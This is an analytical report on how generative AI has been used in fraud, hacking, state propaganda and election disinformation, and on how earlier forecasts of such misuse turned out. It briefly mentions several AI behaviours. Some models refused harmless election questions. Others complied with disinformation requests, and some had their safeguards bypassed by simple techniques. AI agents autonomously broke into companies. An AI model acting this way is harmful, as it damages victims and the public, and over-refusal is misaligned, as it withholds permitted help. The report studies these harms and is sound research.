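AI changed hacking much less. Coding assistants saved time for people who could already program, while beginners still did better with ready-made scripts. Products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safety limits, attracted much discussion but few reports of useful results. People who claimed to have developed one of them said it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on an open-weight model that anyone could use. By 2026 coding assistants were normal on the forums, but members who announced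 a finished program often later complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Romance fraud shows both the appeal of AI and its drawbacks. In early 2025, one member claimed to answer customers in real time with a cloned voice and occasionally to hold deepfake video calls. Others thought that potential victims had turned to chatbots for company or had become suspicious of everyone. A member advised someone who worked with a real woman to advertise this and charge more, so being suspected of using AI can reduce a fraudster's income.

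Safety limits on mainstream chatbots also slowed criminals down. From late 2024, members had trouble finding workarounds that lasted more than a few days or a week. Under the cost model, losing time and accounts probably matters when a simpler method is available, even to someone with no reputation to lose.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) counts mentions of AI, rather than evidence of its use, in 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a darknet forum modelled on Reddit. Only 0.30% of these mentioned AI, though the monthly rate rose about 20-fold after ChatGPT's release. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions, but only 1.04% of its posts and comments mentioned AI. These shares are too low to support the abstract's claim that AI "saturates" such communities.

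The first mention of AI in the bank fraud community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the money laundering community after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as slow adoption by the people who carry out frauds and move the money. The evidence for the delay is weak because the two communities are small and had only three and five mentions of AI. At the 0.09% rate found in the communities that deal in stolen cards, they would have had about six and ten, so chance could explain much of the difference.

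How often a group mentions AI also seems to be a poor guide to how much the group uses it. Hackers on Dread talked about AI the most, but Hughes and colleagues found that the people who profited from it were mainly spammers and romance scammers. Criminals with a profitable method have little reason to tell competitors about it.

Both studies cover forums that anyone can join, so they miss professional gangs and private groups. Hughes and colleagues admit this, but they argue that a useful method would have produced sellers and tutorials on the open forums, as earlier methods did. They found hardly any sellers or tutorials outside the spam and fraud businesses.

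### Reports from AI companies

AI companies can see how people use their chatbots, including people who never post on a forum. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including a probable scam from Cambodia that offered people paid tasks and comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less foreign-sounding. This matches what researchers found in the Barracuda emails.

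IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had seen no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities. Anthropic has described cyber-espionage groups using its coding assistant to run ordinary hacking tools on a larger scale, though Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that stressed how often these attempts failed.

Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a single actor may use several companies' models at different stages. A Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban asked ChatGPT for prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator, according to OpenAI's October 2025 report. People who run open-weight models don't appear in these reports. The companies also choose which cases to publish and don't estimate how many they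 miss, so a longer list of cases doesn't necessarily mean more misuse.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

The only detailed comparison of one harmful operation before and after it adopted AI comes from state propaganda. Wack and colleagues studied the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. The outlet switched to AI rewriting around 20 September.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in spring and early summer. Wack and colleagues chose those busier months as the baseline because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with the lull would have exaggerated the effect. The operators might also have been reorganising during the lull, perhaps with new staff or software. Wack and colleagues concede that they can't rule out other changes inside the operation.

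AI may have raised output by giving the operators more stories to use. When they copied articles word for word, they needed originals that already had the right slant, so they relied on a few hyperpartisan sites. With a language model, they could add the slant to a Fox News story or to a Russian state media report in another language. Notes from the model sometimes remained in the published text and revealed its instructions. One described the article as favouring Republicans and Trump and portraying Democrats and Biden negatively. Other notes showed that the operators had also used the model to score news stories for importance, probably to help choose which ones to use.

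Wack and colleagues also tested whether the site's subjects became more varied. They used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i in the article. Entropy is zero if an article has only one topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the paper describes as almost double, although it is an increase of about 55%. It is also an indirect test, because it measures how mixed each article is. A site could add sport, weather and cookery without changing the average, provided that each article kept to one subject.

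Another model scored how well each article fitted a short description such as "The text mentions guns." These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for June and October 2023:

| Description | June, before AI | October, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, so the site's topics would probably have changed whatever the operators did. The increases in coverage of guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The new sources may explain these increases, since a site that starts rewriting Fox News stories will pick up Fox's emphasis on crime. Wack and colleagues accept that the shift may have been unintended.

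To find out whether readers reacted differently, they surveyed 880 Americans, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. They chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants read an article, rated how far they agreed with its main claim and judged the credibility of the site. In both periods, people who had read an article agreed with its claim substantially more than people who had not. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. Credibility ratings for the two periods differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.51).

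The older articles were copies of human writing, so AI rewriting preserved their persuasiveness without increasing it. The result covers 20 articles on one war, and participants had agreed to read them, so it can't show how many people would have found the site or stayed on it.

Wack and colleagues think the steady supply of borrowed news made the site look real, so that it could plant more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Most of the AI text was therefore probably not meant to persuade anyone. One of the invented stories claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

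### More output, but little attention

DC Weekly's methods spread. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network analysis company Graphika, describes CopyCop, an operation with links to a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence. CopyCop overlaps with Storm-1516, the pro-Russian operation on NewsGuard's list. In 2025 it set up more than 200 websites, many of them imitating media outlets and political organisations in the United States, France and Canada. It uses language models to copy, translate and edit mainstream news, and its sites have also published prompts by mistake.

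The security firm Recorded Future has attributed CopyCop's later text to uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. Musser predicted this kind of move in 2023. Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, also grew. The research groups Check First and Reset Tech counted 230 separate items from it in the year to June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, more than three times as many a month. They attributed much of the increase to AI tools, though investigators also find more of a campaign's output once they know about it.

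Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed these and other operations and concluded that AI had made them faster and larger, but that the material was mostly poor and reached few real people. Spamouflage, a large pro-China operation, used AI-generated presenters whose lips did not match their words. Another network, which Graphika called Falsos Amigos, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to disguise articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, but some of its pictures still carried the CGTN logo.

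The judgement about quality is open to doubt because investigators find careless operators more easily. To use invented numbers, if there were 20 careless and 20 careful operations, and investigators found 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, they would know of 18 operations. Of those, 16 would look amateurish, although half of all operations were competent. The bias may be growing, since OpenAI reported in October 2025 that some operators had begun to remove the best-known signs of AI writing, according to IT Brew.

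A few posts can also succeed when average engagement is low. The French agency that monitors foreign interference reported that the Russian operation was very highly visible, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that its posts received little engagement. Both may be true if most items fail and one in a hundred reaches a politician or a newspaper. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had 120 million views by one count, or about 27,000 for each of its roughly 4,500 videos. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy did not regard these views as a sign of real interest.

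Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a more advanced system that collects data on individuals and writes messages to suit them. Graphika has not seen convincing evidence of a campaign that works this way. GoLaxy may have been exaggerating to win customers, or such a campaign may exist and have gone unnoticed, and evidence from failed operations can't show which is true.

### Whether states came late

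State operators have money and can deny involvement, so neither cost nor reputation should have delayed them much. The dates suggest a short delay at most. These are the earliest reasonably firm ones:

| Actor | Earliest dated evidence of AI use |
|---|---|
| CNET | November 2022 |
| AI content farms | Spring 2023, when NewsGuard listed 49 |
| Spamouflage | 2023, AI newsreaders in videos |
| DC Weekly | 20 September 2023, articles |

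DC Weekly switched almost ten months after ChatGPT's release and about five months after NewsGuard's first list. Most of these dates record when someone noticed the use of AI, which may have begun much earlier. One website is also a small sample of state propaganda, and states were not late with every tool. Spamouflage was already promoting AI newsreaders in 2023.

DC Weekly had little reason to adopt generative AI quickly because copying articles cost it almost nothing, and its operators may not have seen the advantages of rewriting them until later.

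States can pay people to write instead of relying on AI text, as two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 show. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, says it ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and hired local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published was original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. An operator that can pay salaries can hire people whose work gives it credibility that generated articles don't, and use AI for tasks that honest employees would refuse.

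The Iranian operation relied more on volume. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, and became more active after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026. Antoniuk adds that its AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned another pro-Russian group in August 2026, which promoted an Israel-based think tank that put real researchers' names on work that was not theirs.

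Using a chatbot can still expose a state's covert operations. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operators had ChatGPT write updates for their bosses, which helped OpenAI link Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. Covert accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also used ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Musser's model includes the cost of replacing a banned account but not the harm of being identified, which could be far greater for a government that depends on deniability than for a spammer, who would lose only the account.

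Some state operators are less worried about exposure, as DC Weekly's near-copies show. Those who want to stay hidden can run an open-weight model on their own computers, as CopyCop apparently did, and leave no records with an AI company.

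## How earlier forecasts of AI misuse turned out

Researchers forecast automated phishing, fake news and propaganda years before the operations described in the last few sections began, and those forecasts are now old enough to check. Most are hard to prove wrong because they lack either a date or a measure of harm, so it helps to look separately at who they thought would use the tools, how much those people would produce, and what effect the output would have.

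### The 2018 report

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so their forecast ran until about February 2023. They expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets, and typical attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They gave no numbers and warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts".

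Brundage and colleagues' main example was spear phishing, which uses personal details to fool a particular person. A tailored message works better than a generic one but takes skilled labour, so most attackers send generic messages in bulk. They reasoned that software able to do the research and writing would weaken this trade-off, and that tailored messages would make up a growing share of attacks.

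The earlier forecasts were right about the mechanism, as the experiment with 7,700 people showed, but they seem to have been years too early in predicting when attackers would use it. In the Barracuda emails, bulk senders adopted AI first, although they had the least use for tailored messages.

The political scenarios had mixed results. A fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender circulated in March 2022, within the five years, but it was crude. The report also suggested that software could write and publish fake news stories, as software already did for routine financial and sports news. NewsGuard published its first list of AI content farms in spring 2023, a few months after the five years ended. Nobody has documented a convincing case of the personalised campaigns in swing districts that the report described.

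Brundage and colleagues' broadest forecast about adoption has held up best. They expected criminals and authoritarian governments to use more AI as the rest of society did, because a general-purpose technology eventually becomes easier to use than to avoid. Spammers and ordinary publishers adopted AI-generated text at a similar pace.

### The 2023 report on influence operations

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues wrote most of *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) before ChatGPT's release and published it a few weeks after. Musser co-wrote the report, which includes a simpler version of Musser's break-even condition. Its only high-confidence judgement was that language models would be useful for influence operations. Its other forecasts were a list of seven possible changes, with no dates or amounts.

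| Possible change | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Probably right, though many newcomers wanted income |
| Hired firms become more important | Such firms are active, but there is no count from before |
| Larger campaigns | Right for DC Weekly, CopyCop and Operation Overload |
| Cheaper testing of messages | A few signs, such as TikTok avatars that changed appearance |
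| New tactics, such as persuasion by chatbot | No convincing case from a state |
| More credible and persuasive messages | About as persuasive as human propaganda |
| Propaganda harder to discover | Mixed: less copied text, but leftover prompts and company logs |

The sixth row is based partly on *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which is also the source of the GPT-3 results in the cost section. The researchers surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021 about the main claims of six real propaganda articles, probably from Russia or Iran. Of those who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

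Dropping the two GPT-3 articles that didn't make the intended point raised the second figure to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the original. Editing the prompts and choosing the best of three articles on each topic raised it to 52.7%. The 52.7% figure probably overstates GPT-3's performance, because the best articles were chosen using the same survey results, and some may have scored well by chance.

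Later models have made the writing more convincing. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues gave 13 models 2,200 requests for British election disinformation, including false voting dates for particular areas. Most models broadly complied. The few that refused also refused harmless questions about elections. In experiments with 2,340 people, text from almost every model released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time.

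In their 2023 report, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues asked when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public, and noted the lack of free ones in 2022. That uncertainty had largely disappeared by the time the report was published. They also thought propagandists could use models to avoid the risk of hiring real writers, since freelance journalists had exposed an earlier Russian outlet by looking into who employed them. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 still hired local researchers.

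The report did not forecast how many people AI propaganda would sway. It warned that clicks and shares are poor measures of influence and cited a study that found no substantial change in the attitudes of Twitter users who had interacted with Russian troll accounts.

### Warnings before the 2024 elections

The warnings became much stronger as the 2024 elections approached. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects other examples, including a 2023 warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Few of these warnings specified what outcome would prove them wrong. They most clearly implied that deceptive AI content would be common and would affect election results.

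In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to mislead people about politics. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaign material in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently just wanted to improve the material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

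For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a photo editor, video editor or voice actor would have charged for something similar. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, all 39 would have cost less than $12,000. Simon and Altay put total spending in the 2024 American election cycle at over $15 billion.

This is good evidence that AI was unnecessary for the deceptions people noticed. It is weaker evidence about producing fakes in volume, where AI saves the most money, because making a thousand versions without AI at $300 each would cost $300,000. The database also omits any deepfake that nobody detected. A German Marshall Fund list that began in September 2023 had 133 entries, which is more than the database has but still not a large number.

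AI content also made up a small share in other counts. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found that "cheap fakes", which use ordinary editing or misleading context, were seven times as common as AI content in its record of US election misinformation. In Bangladesh, fact-checkers found that cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. Simon and Altay report that researchers collected two million WhatsApp messages in India and identified 1,858 that had gone viral. Fewer than two dozen of these, or about 1%, contained AI content.

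In the best-known American case, a January 2024 robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The penalty probably discouraged such calls more than the low price encouraged them. The penalty was not specific to AI, since the rules on robocalls also apply to human impersonators.

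The warnings about AI-written news sites were more accurate about output. NewsGuard's list of such sites grew more than twentyfold between spring 2023 and the week after the 2024 American election. Nobody has shown that the sites changed the election result.

### The sceptics' forecast

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) predicted in *Misinformation reloaded?* that generative AI would have modest effects at best. They accepted that it could increase the quantity of misinformation, but doubted that people would read more of it. They also doubted that better-looking or personalised falsehoods would persuade many more people.

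As part of their case, they estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to gain more than reliable news does. Suppose someone reads 99 reliable articles for every misleading one. If AI makes reliable news 1% more appealing, that person reads about one more reliable article. Misleading articles would have to become 99% more appealing to gain as many, an increase 99 times as large. If 5% of the articles are misleading, the increase would have to be 95/5, or 19, times as large. The calculation describes an average reader, so it leaves out the small minority who read most of the misinformation.

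The forecast about effects matched the record of 2024 well. Simon and Altay, who reviewed that record, were assessing their own prediction. So were Kapoor and Narayanan, who had also argued in advance that fears of AI misinformation were exaggerated. But both pairs relied heavily on counts made by others, and those counts support their conclusions.

The sceptics' forecasts about publishers were less accurate. In 2023 they thought news organisations would plausibly limit accidental AI errors. Russell and colleagues' later audit found many AI-written newspaper articles with false claims and few papers with a public policy on AI. In July 2025 Simon and Altay still described mainstream outlets' use of AI as generally transparent and responsible. That description fits the news desks of the largest American papers, where AI text is rare, but not the many smaller papers that used it without telling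 readers.

The sceptics also set aside the idea of chatbots that build relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". Since then, software has answered some of Emily Hart's subscribers and romance fraudsters have automated some of their conversations, in both cases to make money rather than win votes.

| Forecast | Who would adopt | Output | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
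| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Right, but too early on tailored attacks | Right | Too vague to score |
| Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023 | Mostly right | Right | No estimate |
| Warnings before the 2024 elections | Partly right | Right on news sites, too high on deepfakes | No sign of the predicted harm |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023 | Too trusting of publishers | Allowed for growth | Right for 2024 |

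Those who warned of misuse predicted adoption and output more accurately than effects. The comparison is slightly unfair, because it is easy to predict correctly that people will use and produce more of something when its price is falling fast. The sceptics were right about effects partly because they predicted little change, which is usually a safe prediction for elections.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

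No count comparable to those for 2024 seems to exist yet for the 2025 elections or the American midterms of November 2026. The best-documented campaign of 2025 is InfoLider's in Moldova. The governing pro-European party kept its majority, so the campaign did not win, but nobody knows what the vote would have been without it.

Reported cases suggest that the United States had much more synthetic political content in 2026 than in 2024. Before the vote, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that most state laws on deepfaked political content only required political actors to disclose their use of AI. Reporters also found pro-Trump avatars on TikTok and imitation local news sites that promoted Democrats. These cases don't show that synthetic content changed votes. Estimating its effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not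 see it.

### Why more output brought little influence

Text can influence only people who read it. In the GPT-3 experiment, everyone in the treatment groups received an article, and agreement with its claim rose by 19.1 percentage points. Suppose 15,000 people in an electorate of 150 million read such an article. If it persuaded them at the same rate, about 2,900 of them would come to agree with the claim, or 0.002% of the electorate. Ten more articles would add nothing unless new people read them.

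Distributing misinformation costs more than producing it, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that generative AI lowers only the cost of production. Even campaigns that pay for distribution get little benefit. Simon and Altay cite an eight-month experiment in which about 1.7 million American voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each, with minimal effects. An analysis of 40 earlier field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Covert propaganda may persuade differently from open advertising, but a chatbot gives a propagandist no obvious advantage over a well-funded campaign.

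Demand also limits the effect of AI misinformation. The people who read most misinformation tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they go looking for it. They already agree with the general message, so the quality of any one item hardly matters. An Indian video cut the word "not" from a speech in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would not win. The edit required no AI, and a better fake would probably have reached the same people. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false stories before the American vote, one about people eating pets and the other about federal hurricane relief. Donald Trump repeated the pet story in a televised debate, which spread it more widely than any content farm could have.

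The sceptics' argument is weaker when platforms supply the audience. The Facebook networks in Sri Lanka and Vietnam drew tens of millions of views and reactions. Facebook's recommendations can bring readers to an unknown page for free, and Facebook pays pages that attract them. Total attention is still limited, so these posts must have displaced other content. Little changed if that content was other false stories, but the harm could be considerable if it was accurate news. View counts can't distinguish the two.

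Daepp and colleagues also dispute the explanation, presenting the Indian creators' fear of lawsuits and lost clients as an alternative to theories that stress the quality, cost and distribution of deepfakes. The two accounts may describe different people. The creators with large audiences had reputations to protect, while many of the anonymous operators with nothing to lose, such as those behind CopyCop, had few readers. If so, the most dangerous actors would be those with both a large audience and little to fear from exposure. Some Facebook pages fit that description, and so do politicians whose supporters don't mind fakes.

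### Effects that are slow to appear

Counting deepfakes in an election year can't show whether AI text does gradual damage. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had already distinguished a message's effect on opinions from its effect on trust in information generally. Their example of a slow effect is a claim the Soviet Union spread in the 1980s, that the American government had created HIV. A 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. A study two years after the campaign would have missed most of its effect. But the belief had other sources, including a real history of medical abuse, so even in this case it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed.

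There is some experimental evidence that deepfakes reduce trust. In a small German study that Simon and Altay describe, people who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted. Adena and colleagues' experiment with a genuine photograph showed that people already suspect honest publishers too.

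Surveys would be slow to detect a gradual decline in trust in news caused by AI. If AI lowered trust by half a percentage point a year, the drop would take almost nine years to reach about 4.4 points, the smallest difference that two surveys of 1,000 people each can reliably detect. Larger surveys would find it sooner but could not separate AI's effect from the effects of political polarisation or the decline of local papers.

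Search engines and chatbots pose a similar problem, because they can show people false text that has no audience of its own. Sites dominated by AI-generated text already appear often in Bing's results, and ChatGPT cited the fake local news network when NPR questioned it. Simon and Altay think that other sources and readers' existing beliefs will limit the damage. They note that only 7% of people in a 2025 survey of 46 markets used generative AI for news. They concede that chatbots could do more harm by drawing readers away from better sources than by making errors.

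People can also use the argument from slow effects to excuse any failed forecast, since the damage could always come later. The argument can be tested if someone chooses a measure in advance. NPR's test is a good choice, because researchers could ask the same chatbots the same questions about congressional races before each election and count how many answers cite fake sites.

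## Forecasting misuse of more capable systems

Past forecasts of AI misuse were better at predicting who would use the tools than at predicting the harm. The order in which different groups adopt generative AI could make forecasts of users more precise, if forecasters can turn it into a rule and apply it before a new tool spreads.

### Five conditions

The actors that took up AI text earliest and used it most heavily had five things in common. Each extra page or message could bring them more money. Their quality bar was low. They lost almost nothing when an article was dull or an email was ignored. They were anonymous enough to start again under another name. They could use the tool without special skill, equipment or permission. The more of these conditions a misuse meets, the sooner people will adopt it in bulk once an adequate tool exists.

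Scoring some known cases gives a rough check. In this table "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half.

| Actor | Volume income | Low quality bar | Cheap failures | Anonymity | Easy access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| DC Weekly | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Fraudster posing as a chief executive | no | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
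| Corporate press office | no | partly | partly | no | yes | 2 |

The rule ranks the content farm, DC Weekly and the fraudster in the right order. It fails on press offices, which score no higher than the fraudster but adopted AI early, probably because a chatbot saves their staff time on routine writing. So an actor with a low score may still adopt early when the tool only helps employees with ordinary work. The check also overstates the rule's accuracy, because the rule's conditions come from some of the same cases.

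Here are the scores for four misuses of more capable systems:

| Misuse | Volume income | Low quality bar | Cheap failures | Anonymity | Easy access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated fraud | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | 4½ |
| Hacking for profit | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | 4 |
| State hacking | no | partly | no | partly | yes | 2 |
| Biological weapons | no | no | no | partly | no | ½ |

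These scores are judgements, and someone else could easily move a few of them by half a point. Fraud loses half a point because a victim has to believe the message. Hacking for profit also loses some because an attack must work and the strongest models are not open to everyone. A spy agency usually wants particular documents from a particular ministry, so breaking into a hundred other organisations doesn't help it, and getting caught can expose its methods. A biological weapon meets almost none of the conditions, because nobody earns money per attempt and a failed attempt can infect its maker or bring the police. Materials and laboratory skill are also hard to get, even for someone with easy access to a chatbot.

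The rule should therefore apply to automated fraud and hacking for profit. It should apply to state hacking only where states behave like criminals, and it should not apply to biological weapons.

### Hacking in 2026

Hacking for profit is the best test of the rule because most of the evidence is newer than the pattern the rule is based on. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. Without further help, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker spent about $5,000 on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic.

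Each attempt cost about $4.17 and one in twelve succeeded, so a successful break-in cost about $50. A human hacker charging a hypothetical $100 a site would have cost $120,000 in total, or $1,200 per success. The 8% success rate was workable only because nobody had to check every attempt. Failures that cost this little and need no checking lead to early adoption. The figures don't include the hacker's earnings, which matter for a rule that starts with income.

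Other reports describe similar attacks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) attributes the compromise to a financially motivated actor using a group of AI agents. *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (Jones, 2026) reports a campaign that used software made for testing a company's own defences. India's national cybersecurity agency has also warned of AI-assisted fraud, in which attackers abuse trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

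The widest count is from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that the security writer Daniel Miessler introduced in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). It lists 289 published reports of attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects the use of AI. It separates attacks in which AI only assisted a person from those in which AI did some or all of the attacking.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
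|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

According to the site, it counts only what people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers. The share of attacks that ran by themselves is a better guide than the total, since more reporting alone raises the total. But journalists may prefer stories about such attacks, which would raise the share too.

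Saxe argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers could already breach most networks when they chose to, and that AI had not yet produced a surge in their success. This may well be right about any single target. If so, AI's effect would be on how many targets one person can attack, which is what changed in the September case.

State hackers fit the rule less well. Five of the site's entries for February 2024 concern state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and these are earlier than nearly all its entries on profit-seeking hackers. Like the press offices, these groups used AI to assist staff who already had the skills.

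The rule might still explain who lets AI carry out attacks unsupervised. On 16 November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that ran without a human at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google named no group or state, that the targets included French media and education websites, and that such automated tools leave many traces. This makes them better suited to a criminal who can move on to the next site than to a spy who needs to stay hidden.

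Some espionage also leaves obvious traces, though. *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (SC Media, 2026) describes a campaign against government systems in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan whose operators left their logs on 13 servers, where researchers found them. It isn't clear that the operators worked for a state. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that both state-linked and criminal hackers are adopting AI agents. States probably won't lag criminals by years in adopting AI.

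### How long adoption took

A rule about order needs a time scale. These are the dated events that bear on it:

| Event | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 0 |
| NewsGuard lists 49 AI content farms | Spring 2023 | about 5 |
| DC Weekly switches to AI rewriting | 20 September 2023 | almost 10 |
| Reports of five state-linked hacking groups using ChatGPT | February 2024 | 14 to 15 |
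| Google reports an attack without a human | 16 November 2026 | almost 48 |

Only DC Weekly's date records the switch itself. The others set only a latest possible date for adoption. If a tool became available at time T and someone found an actor using it at time F, the actor adopted it somewhere between the two, and its lag is

0 ≤ lag ≤ F − T.

The 49 content farms therefore adopted AI within about five months, before DC Weekly did. The hacking groups could have started as early as December 2022 or as late as January 2024, so these dates don't show whether they adopted AI before or after DC Weekly.

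Some actors can appear to adopt AI later than others only because they hide it better. Suppose content farms and spies start using a chatbot on the same day. Analysts find the content farms after three months, because the farms publish everything they make, but take 15 months to find the spies. The spies will appear to have adopted the chatbot a year after the content farms.

The starting date is uncertain too. Some of the 49 farms may have used models older than ChatGPT, as CNET did. For attacks without a human, ChatGPT's release is the wrong starting date, because ChatGPT could not carry one out. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from end to end by itself. Counting from that announcement gives a lag of about seven months at most, instead of four years. Averaging the lags in the table without considering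 what each misuse required gives a meaningless number.

### Who gets the tool first

Almost anyone could use ChatGPT from the day of its release, so differences in adoption came from the actors themselves. Companies now sometimes hold back their strongest models, which delays access for everyone they exclude. The earliest date an actor could use one of these models is its release date plus the delay in access and the time the actor takes to adopt it.

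On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful actors had anything similar, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme, Project Glasswing, led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But in August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also has strong cyber capabilities.

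In one test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of protected Claude models. Anthropic gains commercially if people distrust open-weight rivals, but another evaluation had a similar result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the offensive-hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the safety non-profit SaferAI.

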